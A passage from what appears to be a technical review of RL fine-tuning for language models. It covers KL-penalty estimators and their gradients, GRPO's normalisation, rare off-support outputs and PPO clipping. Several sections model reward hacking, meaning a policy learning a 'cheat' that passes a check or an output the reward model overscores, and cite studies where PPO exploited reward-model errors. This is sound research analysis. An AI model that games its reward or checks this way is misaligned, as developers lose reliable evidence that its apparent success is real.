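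Models trained without any penalty did better on test problems similar to the training set, but collapsed on the much harder Apex 2025 problems when the researchers measured success over many attempts. The conditional penalty outperformed the ordinary one on all three test sets. These are single-seed results on one small model. The protection was also incomplete, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the parameters that all outputs share.

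The penalty is weakest on hard prompts, where few samples are correct. With n correct samples in a group of G, the penalty's average gradient is proportional to (n − 1)/G. In groups of four, as in these experiments, this factor is 3/4 when all four samples are correct, 1/4 when two are, and zero when only one is.

### How much of the collapse does noise explain?

Random rewards isolate the effect of noise better than real ones, because the average reward gradient is zero when a coin flip decides each reward. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, find that under random rewards the expected entropy falls only when p is between 0.176 and 0.824, the same range in which the two-output entropy is concave. Entropy rose when they disabled ratio clipping, and they attribute its fall in the other runs to clipping. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy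 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping settings also influenced whether entropy rose or fell in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on random rewards, averaged over three seeds. Noise alone therefore does not reliably lower entropy in language models.

Random steps also accumulate slowly. If each update shifts the log ratio of two answers by 0.01 in a random direction, the typical shift after 1,000 updates is about 0.32, enough to turn a ratio of 3:1 into roughly 4:1 or 2:1. If the updates all went in the same direction, the shift would be 10, which changes the ratio by a factor of about 22,000. Random drift matters more when batches are small, steps are large or training is very long, and when feedback amplifies an early random shift.

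Several effects may also push a policy consistently in one direction. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that GRPO systematically favours the dominant correct solution, whereas Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found it neutral among correct solutions. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many policy gradient algorithms naturally reduce entropy, and that numerical precision affects how much.

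Huang and colleagues claim only that accumulated noise partly explains the collapse. Its contribution is hard to quantify, because their theorem covers one step at a time and assumes a curvature condition that nobody has verified for a large model. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that noise helps decide which of several equally good answers survives, while the speed and extent of the collapse depend more on systematic effects such as feedback and clipping.

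## Does the KL penalty as implemented aim at the stated optimum?

Sampling noise scatters trained policies around a target, but the way the KL penalty is implemented can also change which policy training aims for. Training estimates the penalty from sampled responses, and an estimator whose value is correct on average can still push the parameters in the wrong direction.

### Three estimators

For a response y sampled from the policy, let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y), which is above 1 if fine-tuning has made y rarer. The common estimators are

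k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The average of k1 over the policy's own samples is the reverse KL by definition. The average of k3 is the same, because ρ averages to 1 and so the extra term ρ − 1 averages to zero. The average of k2 only approximates the reverse KL. These are their values in the running example when the policy is the ideal optimum for β = 0.5.

| Estimator | Value on a or b | Value on c | Average | Standard deviation |
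|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.73 | −1.27 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| k2 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| k3 | 0.21 | 1.29 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

k3 looks like the best choice, since it is unbiased, never negative and less noisy than k1 here. GRPO uses it for those reasons. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, object that these are virtues in a measurement, while training needs a good gradient. Even as a measurement, k3 can have infinite variance when the two distributions differ greatly in their tails.

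### In the reward or in the loss

The usual PPO recipe subtracts β·k1 from the reward as a plain number. GRPO instead adds β·k3 to the loss and lets automatic differentiation compute the gradient. The two placements have different effects because the parameters influence the average of an estimator k in two ways, through the value of k on each sample and through which samples the policy produces. If k is unbiased, the product rule gives

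∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π(y)]

An estimator in the loss supplies only E[∇k], and one in the reward supplies only E[k ∇log π(y)].

The gradient of k1 is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero over samples from π because the probabilities always sum to one. Using k1 as a loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, while using it in the reward gives the exact reverse-KL gradient.

Differentiating k2 gives −log ρ ∇log π(y), the same expression that k1 gives when it is put in the reward. So k2 as a loss also gives the exact gradient, even though its value is a biased estimate of the KL.

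For k3,

E[∇k3] = E[(1 − ρ) ∇log π(y)] = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that the penalty arises here by accident. It comes entirely from the term ρ − 1, which is meant to reduce variance. Doubling that term would leave the estimator's average value unchanged but double the strength of the penalty.

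Putting k3 in the reward is worse. Its expected gradient is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, and the two almost cancel near the reference. At larger distances, the penalty can push the policy further from the reference. In the table, fine-tuning has already cut the probability of c from 0.60 to 0.17. Because k3 is larger for c than for a or b, the k3 penalty lowers that probability further. k1 is negative for c, so a k1 penalty raises it.

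According to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), the AlpacaFarm implementation of PPO also modifies k1 by raising negative values to zero, which reduces variance but biases the estimate. In the running example, this removes the bonus that protects c. At β = 0.5, the extra reward for a and b then always exceeds their penalty, so the probability of c falls to zero.

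### Where each version settles

If we treat the whole response as a single choice, k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss both have π* as their fixed point, the policy at which the expected update is zero. The same is true of any unbiased estimator that appears in both the reward and the loss. Using k1 as a loss optimises the unpenalised objective, which doesn't determine how the policy splits probability between equally good answers.

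When k3 is used as a loss, the fixed point is the forward-KL optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues derived. In the running example at β = 0.5, this optimum is close to π* and scores 0.008 lower on the stated objective.

The difference is much larger for outputs that the reference rarely produces. Liu and colleagues compare how strongly each version pulls an output back towards its reference probability. The correct pull is −log ρ, which is 4.6 for an output that has become 100 times as likely as it was under the reference. k3 as a loss gives 1 − ρ, which is 0.99 in that case and never exceeds 1. Once multiplied by β, this pull is at most β, so it cannot restrain an output whose reward exceeds the average by more than β.

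Suppose the reference cannot solve a problem honestly, but once in a million attempts it produces a cheat that passes the check. At β = 0.1, the ideal optimum produces the cheat 2.2% of the time, while the fixed point of k3 as a loss produces it 90% of the time. Forward KL averages over the reference's outputs, so it is only about 2.3 nats for the shift to 90%, while reverse KL is about 12. Training still has to sample the cheat before reinforcing it, but after that, k3 as a loss protects far less against reward exploitation than the stated objective would.

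For outputs that have become rarer, k3's pull is instead too strong. At one hundredth of the reference probability, the correct pull is −4.6 and k3's is −99. Such outputs seldom appear in a batch, but when one does, the update can be very large.

### Telling a wrong target from a missed one

Tang and Munos separated these two failures on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs and random rewards, where they could compute π* exactly. They started from the reference policy, trained with batches of 4, 16 or 64 samples, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

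With the correct gradient, the policy moved towards π* but levelled off short of it, and larger batches reduced the remaining distance. With k3 as a loss, the policy stayed far from π* however large the batch. Larger batches instead brought it closer to the forward-KL optimum, which is the wrong target.

### Single tokens and whole responses

Most code computes the penalty one token at a time. The reverse KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so the value comes out right. The gradient may not, because an early token also determines which situations come later and how much divergence the policy incurs there. The full gradient is

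E[ Σ_t ( Σ_{s≥t} log(π(y_s)/π_ref(y_s)) ) ∇log π(y_t) ]

where each probability is conditional on the preceding tokens. A token-level loss keeps only the term s = t. The early token therefore doesn't pay for the divergence that follows from it.

In the earlier example, opening X always leads to a reward of 0.5, while under the reference, opening Y leads to 0 or 1 equally often. At β = 0.1, the odds of Y over X are about 74 to 1 at the ideal optimum, but about 148 to 1 under a token-level loss with the correct gradient at each token. The extra factor of 2 is the exponential of the 0.69 nats by which the policy diverges from the reference after Y to secure the reward of 1. If an opening required 10 nats of later divergence, the factor would be about 22,000.

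Liu and colleagues prove their result for k2 by treating the whole response as one action, so the proof doesn't cover a token-level k2 loss. Putting k1 in the reward gives the full gradient if each token's update includes the penalties on all later tokens. A token-level k3 loss combines forward KL at each token with prefixes sampled from the policy instead of the reference, so its gradient doesn't match that of any standard divergence between whole responses.

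### Samples from an older policy

Training often takes several gradient steps on one batch, so the samples come from the rollout policy, a slightly older copy of the current policy. If the rollout policy sampled a token 20% of the time and the current policy samples it 10% of the time, a plain average counts that token twice as much as it should. Weighting each sample by the importance weight w = π/π_rollout, here 0.5, corrects this.

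Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, show that GRPO applies such a weight to its reward term but omits it from its KL term. Their correction replaces k3 with w·k3. This changes the gradient even at the first step, when w = 1 for every sample, because w itself depends on the parameters:

∇(w·k3) = k3 ∇log π + ∇k3, at w = 1

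These are the two terms the product rule requires, so the weight also turns the forward-KL gradient into the reverse-KL gradient at each token. Zhang and colleagues' full method beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO, by up to six percentage points on competition mathematics. Their method also changed the clipping and updated the reference policy during training, so we can't credit the gain to the weight alone.

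*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that k2's gradient also becomes biased on older samples, though generally less than k1's or k3's. Correcting the penalty on whole responses is harder because the weight is the product of all the tokens' ratios. If every token had a ratio of 1.01, a 1,000-token response would have a weight of about 21,000.

### What GRPO's division by the standard deviation does

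The original GRPO divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation σ but leaves the penalty alone. This changes the balance between the two in the same way as replacing β with βσ. With pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, σ = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. σ is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 99%, so the penalty weakens relative to the advantages as the policy becomes more reliable.

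Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this leads. They look for a stationary policy, one that is the best response to samples from itself, and ignore clipping. For large groups, it satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − x(y)), where x(y) = (r(y) − E[r]) / (βσ)

Here E[r] and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under π itself. The factor 1/(1 − x) replaces the exponential in π* because GRPO uses k3 as a loss. Outputs with equal rewards still have the same relative probabilities as under the reference policy.

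For pass-or-fail rewards, Vojnovic and Yun solve the equation:

p = ( 2β²p_ref + 1 + √(1 + 4β²p_ref(1 − p_ref)) ) / ( 2(1 + β²) )

The success rate is at least 1/(1 + β²) as long as the reference sometimes succeeds, however rarely. At β = 0.04, reportedly the default in a widely used training library, this bound is 99.8%. For groups of two outputs, the bound is 1 − β, or 96% at the same β.

The table gives fixed points for single-choice outputs, assuming exact gradients and, where σ appears, large groups. The first four numeric columns describe the running example at β = 0.5. The last column gives the share of cheats at β = 0.1 in the one-in-a-million case.

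| Implementation | a | b | c | Gap | Cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 as a loss | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0 | 2.2% |
| k3 as a loss | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.008 | 90% |
| k3 as a loss, advantage divided by σ (GRPO) | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.019 | 99% |
| k1 in the reward, only the task advantage divided by σ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.092 | 100% |
| k1 as a loss | any split | any split | 0 | at least 0.092 | 100% |

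Correcting GRPO's KL gradient while keeping the division by σ would move the policy further from π* in this example. As success approaches 100%, σ goes to zero, and so does the effective weight of the penalty. The pull of k3 on the increasingly rare wrong answer grows fast enough to compensate, but the correct logarithmic pull does not. Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the gradient and also removing the division by σ recovers the form of the standard optimum.

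β may also change by design. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes an early controller that raised β when the measured KL exceeded a chosen value and lowered it when the KL fell short, so π* moved along with it. Developers who keep the penalty now tend to use a small fixed β.

### Evidence from language models

The wrong gradient sometimes makes little visible difference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 mathematics problems at β = 0.001. The curves of reward against KL were similar whether they used k3 as a loss or the correct gradient. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for forward and reverse KL to be nearly equal. When ρ is near 1, log ρ and ρ − 1 are also nearly equal. At ρ = 1.1, they are 0.095 and 0.1. But with β this small, similar curves are weak evidence that the policies were similar.

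The estimators performed differently when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. The two models initially differed greatly, and a token-level k3 loss did little to reduce the KL. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the full gradient over whole responses reduced it faster.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same kind of mathematics problems, with five responses per prompt and β between 0.05 and 1. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by σ, and took each gradient step on fresh samples.

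| Placement | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | reverse KL | stable |
| k1 as a loss | zero | unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | reverse KL minus forward KL | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 as a loss | forward KL at each token | stable |

Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable versions on held-out tests. At β = 0.05, Qwen with k1 in the reward scored 6% higher on mathematics, in relative terms, than Qwen with k3 as a loss. It scored 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which lay outside its training. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the science tests (4%). Using k1 in the reward therefore gave higher scores with both models, but only the Qwen results support the claim that it helps most outside the training distribution.

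In another experiment, putting k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat putting it in the loss alone, which supports the explanation that the biased gradient caused the worse performance. When Shah and colleagues trained on samples from much older policies, none of the four versions had an unbiased gradient. The two stable versions still remained stable, while training without a penalty did not.

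These accuracy gains do not show that k1 in the reward came closer to π*. Raising β lowered accuracy with both stable versions. Training without a penalty did best on a code-prediction task with fresh samples. The same β can restrain a policy more under one version than another, so part of the gain could come from a weaker effective penalty. The runs with k1 in the reward had lower entropy, while those with k3 as a loss had lower forward KL from the reference. Shah and colleagues say that neither measurement directly explains the difference in accuracy.

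## What happens to outputs the reference model almost never produces?

Rare outputs cause problems even when the KL penalty has the correct gradient. An *off-support* output is one that training would almost never sample from the reference policy. Its probability under that policy is tiny but not zero, so the theoretical optimum can still depend heavily on it.

### A ceiling on tilting

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum multiplies no output's reference probability by more than exp(1/β), because Z is at least 1. If the highest reward is R instead, the ceiling becomes exp(R/β):

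π*(y) / π_ref(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z ≤ exp(R/β)

| β | Largest factor, R = 1 | Largest factor, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 403 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 10^13 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10^43 | 2 × 10^130 |

At β = 0.5 and R = 1, an output that the reference model produces 1% of the time can reach at most 7.4%. At β = 0.01, the ceiling limits only outputs rarer than about one in 10^43. A 100-token response is about that rare if the reference model gives each token a probability of 37%, so the ceiling has little effect at this β.

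The ceiling applies to the optimum, and a trained policy can exceed it. When k3 was used as a loss at β = 0.1, the policy at the fixed point produced a cheat 90% of the time, although the reference model produces it only one time in a million. That is a 900,000-fold increase in probability, while the optimum allows at most a 22,000-fold increase. If the reward has heavy-tailed errors, there is no finite R and therefore no ceiling.

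### A high-scoring output that training never samples

Let us add to the running example a fourth output, d, which the reference model produces once in a million attempts. Its proxy reward is 3, but its true reward is 0. Under the ideal optimum, the probability of d is about 0.01% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. It reaches 50% at β ≈ 0.155, so a moderate change in the penalty can take d from negligible to almost the only output.

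Training may never sample d. The chance that 100,000 samples from the reference all miss it is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. If training never samples d, the policy settles near the best distribution over a, b and c. At β = 0.1, that policy has an optimality gap of 0.71 and a true reward of almost 1. The ideal optimum has a true reward of about 0.0008, so failing to reach it protects the developer from almost total reward exploitation in this example.

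If d is instead a correct proof that deserves its score of 3, the same failure hides the best answer. The gap is 0.71 either way. The developer would probably not notice it, because an estimate of log Z from 100,000 reference samples would most likely miss d too.

Larger batches would help find d, but even exact gradients would move the policy slowly. When d has a probability of one in a million and the rest of the policy has settled at β = 0.1, the gradient with respect to d's logit is d's probability times its advantage of about 2.1, or roughly 0.000002. The objective can therefore be nearly flat even when the policy is far from the optimum.

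### Vanishing gradients

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turned this observation into a theorem. For a prompt with expected reward V and rewards between −1 and 1,

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 L γ σ^(2/3)

where L is the output length in tokens, γ is the greatest sensitivity of the logits to the parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. If nearly all the outputs that the policy produces earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, however poor that reward is.

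The reason is easiest to see when V serves as the baseline:

∇V = E[ (r(y) − V) ∇log π(y) ]

The first factor is near zero for almost every output, and the rare exceptions contribute only in proportion to their probability. Since ‖∇log π(y)‖ is at most √2 L γ, this argument also gives a tighter bound, √2 L γ σ.

PPO has the same problem. Its gradient equals the gradient of the expected reward at the start of each round and stays close to it while the policy remains near the rollout policy. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, not of each prompt, so a prompt with little reward variation still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

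Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts whose outputs had a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. On these prompts, the pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so its outputs all scored about equally badly. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and the change in its reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning on correct answers. On IMDB film reviews, where few prompts had this problem, the correlation was 0.72 under both methods.

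These correlations could reflect poor exploration, so Razin and colleagues also used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly. They trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a label outside that set for some examples. Even with exact gradients, reward training failed to learn those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned them quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/σ² under reward training but only as log(1/σ) under supervised training. With a success rate of one in a million, σ is 0.001, so ignoring constants, the time is about 1,000,000 for reward training and 7 for supervised training.

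On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses all lowered that reward, while supervised fine-tuning before PPO raised it to 0.54. With only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the supervised steps, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised fine-tuning. If the supervised model then serves as the reference policy, supervised fine-tuning also changes the optimum, because it raises the reference probability of good answers.

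Those models are tiny by current standards, but newer algorithms have the same difficulty. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports that Dr. GRPO and a newer method, MaxRL, lose training signal as outputs become less varied. The paper's method, which replays earlier outputs, increased the share of groups with a usable signal.

A weak reward signal can also reinforce flawed reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs multi-step problems in which a flawed chain of reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer by luck. Training reinforces the correct step only if the base model already chooses it often enough. Otherwise, the correct step offers no advantage in final reward, and training provably converges to a poor solution that relies on the flawed chain.

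### How unsampled outputs gain probability

So far we have assumed that training can raise an output's probability only if that output appears in a sample. This is true if each output has its own logit. In a neural network, outputs share parameters, so an update on one output can also change the probabilities of outputs that were never sampled.

Suppose the network's only adjustable parameter is the weight it gives to some feature, such as confident wording. Output c lacks the feature, a and b have one unit of it, and d has two. Training without a penalty then increases the weight because a and b earn more reward than c. By the time c's probability has fallen to 1%, the weight has risen by 5 and d has become 367 times as likely, rising from 0.000001 to about 0.00037, although no batch has contained it. Further sampling will soon produce d, and its proxy reward of 3 will then reinforce it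 directly.

The usual safeguards, the reward model and the KL penalty, would not have revealed the rise. Developers usually fit a reward model to responses from the reference or similar models, so its score for d is an extrapolation. A KL penalty estimated from sampled outputs omits d unless d is sampled. Even the exact reverse KL would barely change, since d contributes only about 0.002 nats to it at this stage.

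*(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, trained a policy beyond what its reward model could score reliably. The 124-million-parameter policy had to combine N given numbers (three or four) by arithmetic to reach a target K. The researchers fitted a reward model to ten responses per prompt from the supervised model, then ran PPO using either the reward model's scores or an exact check of the answer. Accuracy kept rising with the exact check, including on combinations of N and K that were not in the training data. With the reward model, it rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level.

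The reward model's weakness was visible before PPO. When it chose the best of five responses on familiar puzzle types, accuracy was 60%, compared with 61.9% for the exact check. With twenty responses on unfamiliar types, accuracy was 12.7% for the reward model and 26.9% for the exact check.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that the KL penalty either stopped the policy from learning or failed to prevent the decline. They replaced it with a rule that gave a response a reward of −40 if any of its tokens lay outside the most likely tokens that make up 95% of the supervised model's probability at that position. Their listed settings for PPO with the reward model include this rule, so it seems to have delayed the decline without preventing it. With neither this rule nor a KL penalty, accuracy quickly fell to zero. A token-by-token limit still permits very unlikely sequences, since ten permitted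 tokens with a probability of 5% each make a sequence with a probability of about 10^-13.

They attribute the decline to responses unlike any that the reward model had seen. The wrong answers they print are more ordinary than that suggests. One uses correct arithmetic to combine 3, 7, 4 and 2 into 23 when the target is 24, and it received a score of 4.2. The supervised model, which solved 43.5% of familiar puzzles, must have made similar mistakes often. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that PPO exploited errors in the reward model, but weaker evidence that it had to go far off-support to do so.

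### Does reinforcement learning leave the reference's support?

A softmax gives every token some probability, so the reference and the trained policy can both produce any string, and training cannot strictly change which outputs are possible. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines *empirical support* as the set of questions on which a model produces at least one verified success in n samples. A question with success probability s enters this set with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Even after 8,192 failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on s is about 0.00037, so an output as rare as d could easily go unseen.

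With pass-or-fail rewards, the theoretical optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor. Wu and colleagues show that this factor is never below 1, so no correct response becomes less likely and no question should become harder to solve. Rare solutions can become likely enough to appear in samples. This holds for the questions used in training, but results on test questions also depend on how the network generalises.

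The best-known claim of expansion comes from ProRL (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL reported that training kept extending the range of problems the model could solve on some hard coding and unfamiliar tasks, but plateaued on others. *The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with ProRL, re-examined two of ProRL's models and several others. It compared each trained model with its starting model on every question, using 1,024 to 16,384 samples depending on the benchmark.

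| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. A question with a success probability near 1/n can count as a gain or a loss by luck, but if the probabilities had not changed, gains and losses would be about equally common. ProRL's counts are far too lopsided to be chance, while the row with 16 gains and 23 losses could well be. Some of ProRL's gains are also real, since its first version still solved more questions than its starting model on three families of puzzles at the largest number of samples tested.

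Losing 175 questions is not what ideal tilting would do, so the losses are best read as an effect of training. Another comparison supports this reading. From the same base model and dataset, supervised fine-tuning gained 49 questions on the OlympiadBench mathematics test and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. (Supervised fine-tuning had the advantage that it can copy solutions the base model would never sample.)

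ProRL's training also made some individual solutions less likely. On AIME 2024 questions that the starting model solved but the trained model did not, training raised the model's per-token perplexity on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, from 1.24 to 1.39. That increase would lower the log probability of a 1,000-token solution by about 114 nats.

ProRL's ceiling is also hard to state because ProRL periodically resets the reference to a more recent policy. If training reached the optimum before each of k resets, the permitted factors would multiply, and the policy after k rounds would be the optimum for β/k relative to the original reference. Long training with resets can therefore reach much rarer outputs than the nominal penalty suggests.

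### Building rare solutions from common steps

Training can sometimes reach a rare solution by learning its parts separately. Suppose a hard problem needs three shortcuts, and the model uses each one 1% of the time when it should. The probability of the full solution is then one in a million. If training on easier problems that need a single shortcut raises each rate to 90%, the model will solve the hard problem 73% of the time.

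Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found something similar in a controlled study, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a Transformer from scratch on chains of symbol replacements, then rewarded it only for ending on the right symbol. On harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution did not fit within the 256-token limit. The starting model solved none of 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts, although neither level was in the training mix. It had learned to merge several replacements into one valid step, such as contracting "bae" directly to "a" instead of going through "bc".

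The reward ignored the intermediate steps, so invalid shortcuts could also have earned it. GRPO kept them rare. If n of the G outputs in a group succeed, and a given kind of step appears in k₊ successes and k₋ failures, the update on that step is proportional to

k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)

Steps that are more common in failures therefore lose probability. Rejection fine-tuning, which imitates successful outputs in full, copied many invalid steps and levelled off earlier. In a second experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, and the model also applied its new shortcuts to a pattern that training had never required. The same generalisation through shared weights can raise d, but here it helps because the shortcuts are valid.

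### A few choices the base model would not make

Training seems to change the model's predictions of single tokens only a little. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The next-token distribution had hardly changed at more than 83% of positions in one version and 98% in the other. Where it had changed substantially, the new most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80% and 90% of cases respectively. But a response made of plausible tokens can still be very improbable. If the base model gives each of thirty tokens a 20% probability, their joint probability is about 10^-21.

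In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter. Their decoder generates the response with Qwen3-4B-Base, but uses the most likely token from a GRPO-trained version wherever the two models' most likely tokens differ. This happens at about 4% of positions. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

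| Method | Accuracy | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own favourite wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's favourite wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

Power sampling, which sharpens the base model's distribution without training, did not recover the gain on AIME. With the same model, it scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, while always choosing the base model's most likely next token scored 16.7% and 13.3%. On the easier MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain for three pairs of models, while inserting tokens recovered at least 86%.

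The comparison is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only makes the base model's likely outputs more likely, but it does not refute it. On AIME, power sampling nearly doubled the share of responses with no final answer, to 22%, and Talwar and colleagues had already found that practical samplers stay far from the power distribution. The failure could therefore come from the sampler. Power sampling also has a different target from reward training, since it favours probable text whether or not the answer is correct.

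The responses with inserted tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, of which about 250 came from the trained model. None of those 250 was the base model's most likely token, so each had a probability of at most 50% under the base model, and their joint probability is below about 10^-75. The base model may still be able to solve the problem, because almost every long text is individually improbable and other correct solutions may be more common. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say that their results do not establish that training creates new reasoning paths. On 19 problems, the base model failed all 16 attempts while the combined decoder succeeded at least once, but 16 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 17%.

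These studies suggest that training can produce practical expansion on selected tasks, particularly where it can combine steps that the model already takes, but that it led to a net loss of solvable questions in the broad comparison. *SAGE* (2026) reports that weakening the KL penalty can enlarge the effective support, but often destabilises training and leads to reward hacking or lower single-attempt accuracy. A weaker penalty can also help or harm at the theoretical optimum, because lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 makes d dominant whether it is a correct proof or an output that the reward model scores too highly.

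## What do ratio clipping and trust regions do that the KL penalty does not?

The KL penalty limits how far a policy can end up from the reference. PPO and GRPO also limit how far it moves from the rollout policy, which generated the current batch of samples. Each further gradient step on the batch takes the policy away from the distribution that produced the data, so the data becomes a less reliable guide to improvement. A *trust region* is the neighbourhood around the rollout policy in which the data stays reliable. An older algorithm, TRPO, enforced a trust region with an explicit limit on divergence, but its second-order calculations require too much compute for large models. PPO instead uses ratio clipping, which requires much less.

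### The clipped objective

For a sampled token, let w be the importance weight π/π_rollout and A the advantage. PPO maximises the average over sampled tokens of

min( wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces w with the nearer limit when w lies outside the range. A common setting is ε = 0.2. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the same rule as a mask that multiplies each token's term wA by 1 or 0. Inside the range the mask is always 1. Outside it, the sign of the advantage matters:

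| Advantage | Ratio w | Effect the update would have | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | above 1.2 | raises a token that has already risen | zero |
| Positive | below 0.8 | brings back a token that has fallen | kept, with weight w |
| Negative | below 0.8 | lowers a token that has already fallen | zero |
| Negative | above 1.2 | brings back a token that has risen | kept, with weight w, however large |

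Clipping can affect training only from the second gradient step on a batch, because at the first step the policy still equals the rollout policy and every ratio is 1.

Clipping stops a token's own gradient from pushing its probability ratio further past the limit, but it does not keep the ratio within the limit. One large step can overshoot, clipping does not then pull the ratio back, and updates on other tokens can keep moving it because all tokens share parameters. This weakness was known before PPO became standard for language models. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 paper by Wang, He and Tan for the finding that clipping neither strictly bounds the ratio nor enforces a well-defined limit on divergence.

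### A fixed anchor and a moving one

The KL penalty normally compares the policy with a fixed reference throughout training, so its pull grows as the policy drifts. Clipping compares the policy with the rollout policy, which changes with every batch, so clipping alone doesn't limit total drift. For example, a token whose probability starts at 0.01 and rises by a factor of 1.2 per batch passes 0.9 after 25 batches. With the KL penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes any output at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference does, however many batches training uses.

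Clipping can also help keep one bad batch from undoing what the policy has learned, which the KL penalty cannot do. Suppose training has correctly raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, and an unlucky batch pushes it down again. The fall reduces the KL penalty, because it brings the probability back towards the reference. Clipping removes the token's downward gradient once its probability reaches 0.72, which is 80% of its value before the batch.

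### Rare tokens get little room

Clipping limits how far a token's probability can move in proportion to its old probability. With ε = 0.2, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops, while a token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, so neither it nor any other token above 0.83 ever meets the upper limit. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single value of ε suits both rare and likely tokens. Letting a token at 0.08 rise by 0.4 would take an ε of about 5, which would also let a token at 0.8 rise by 4, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

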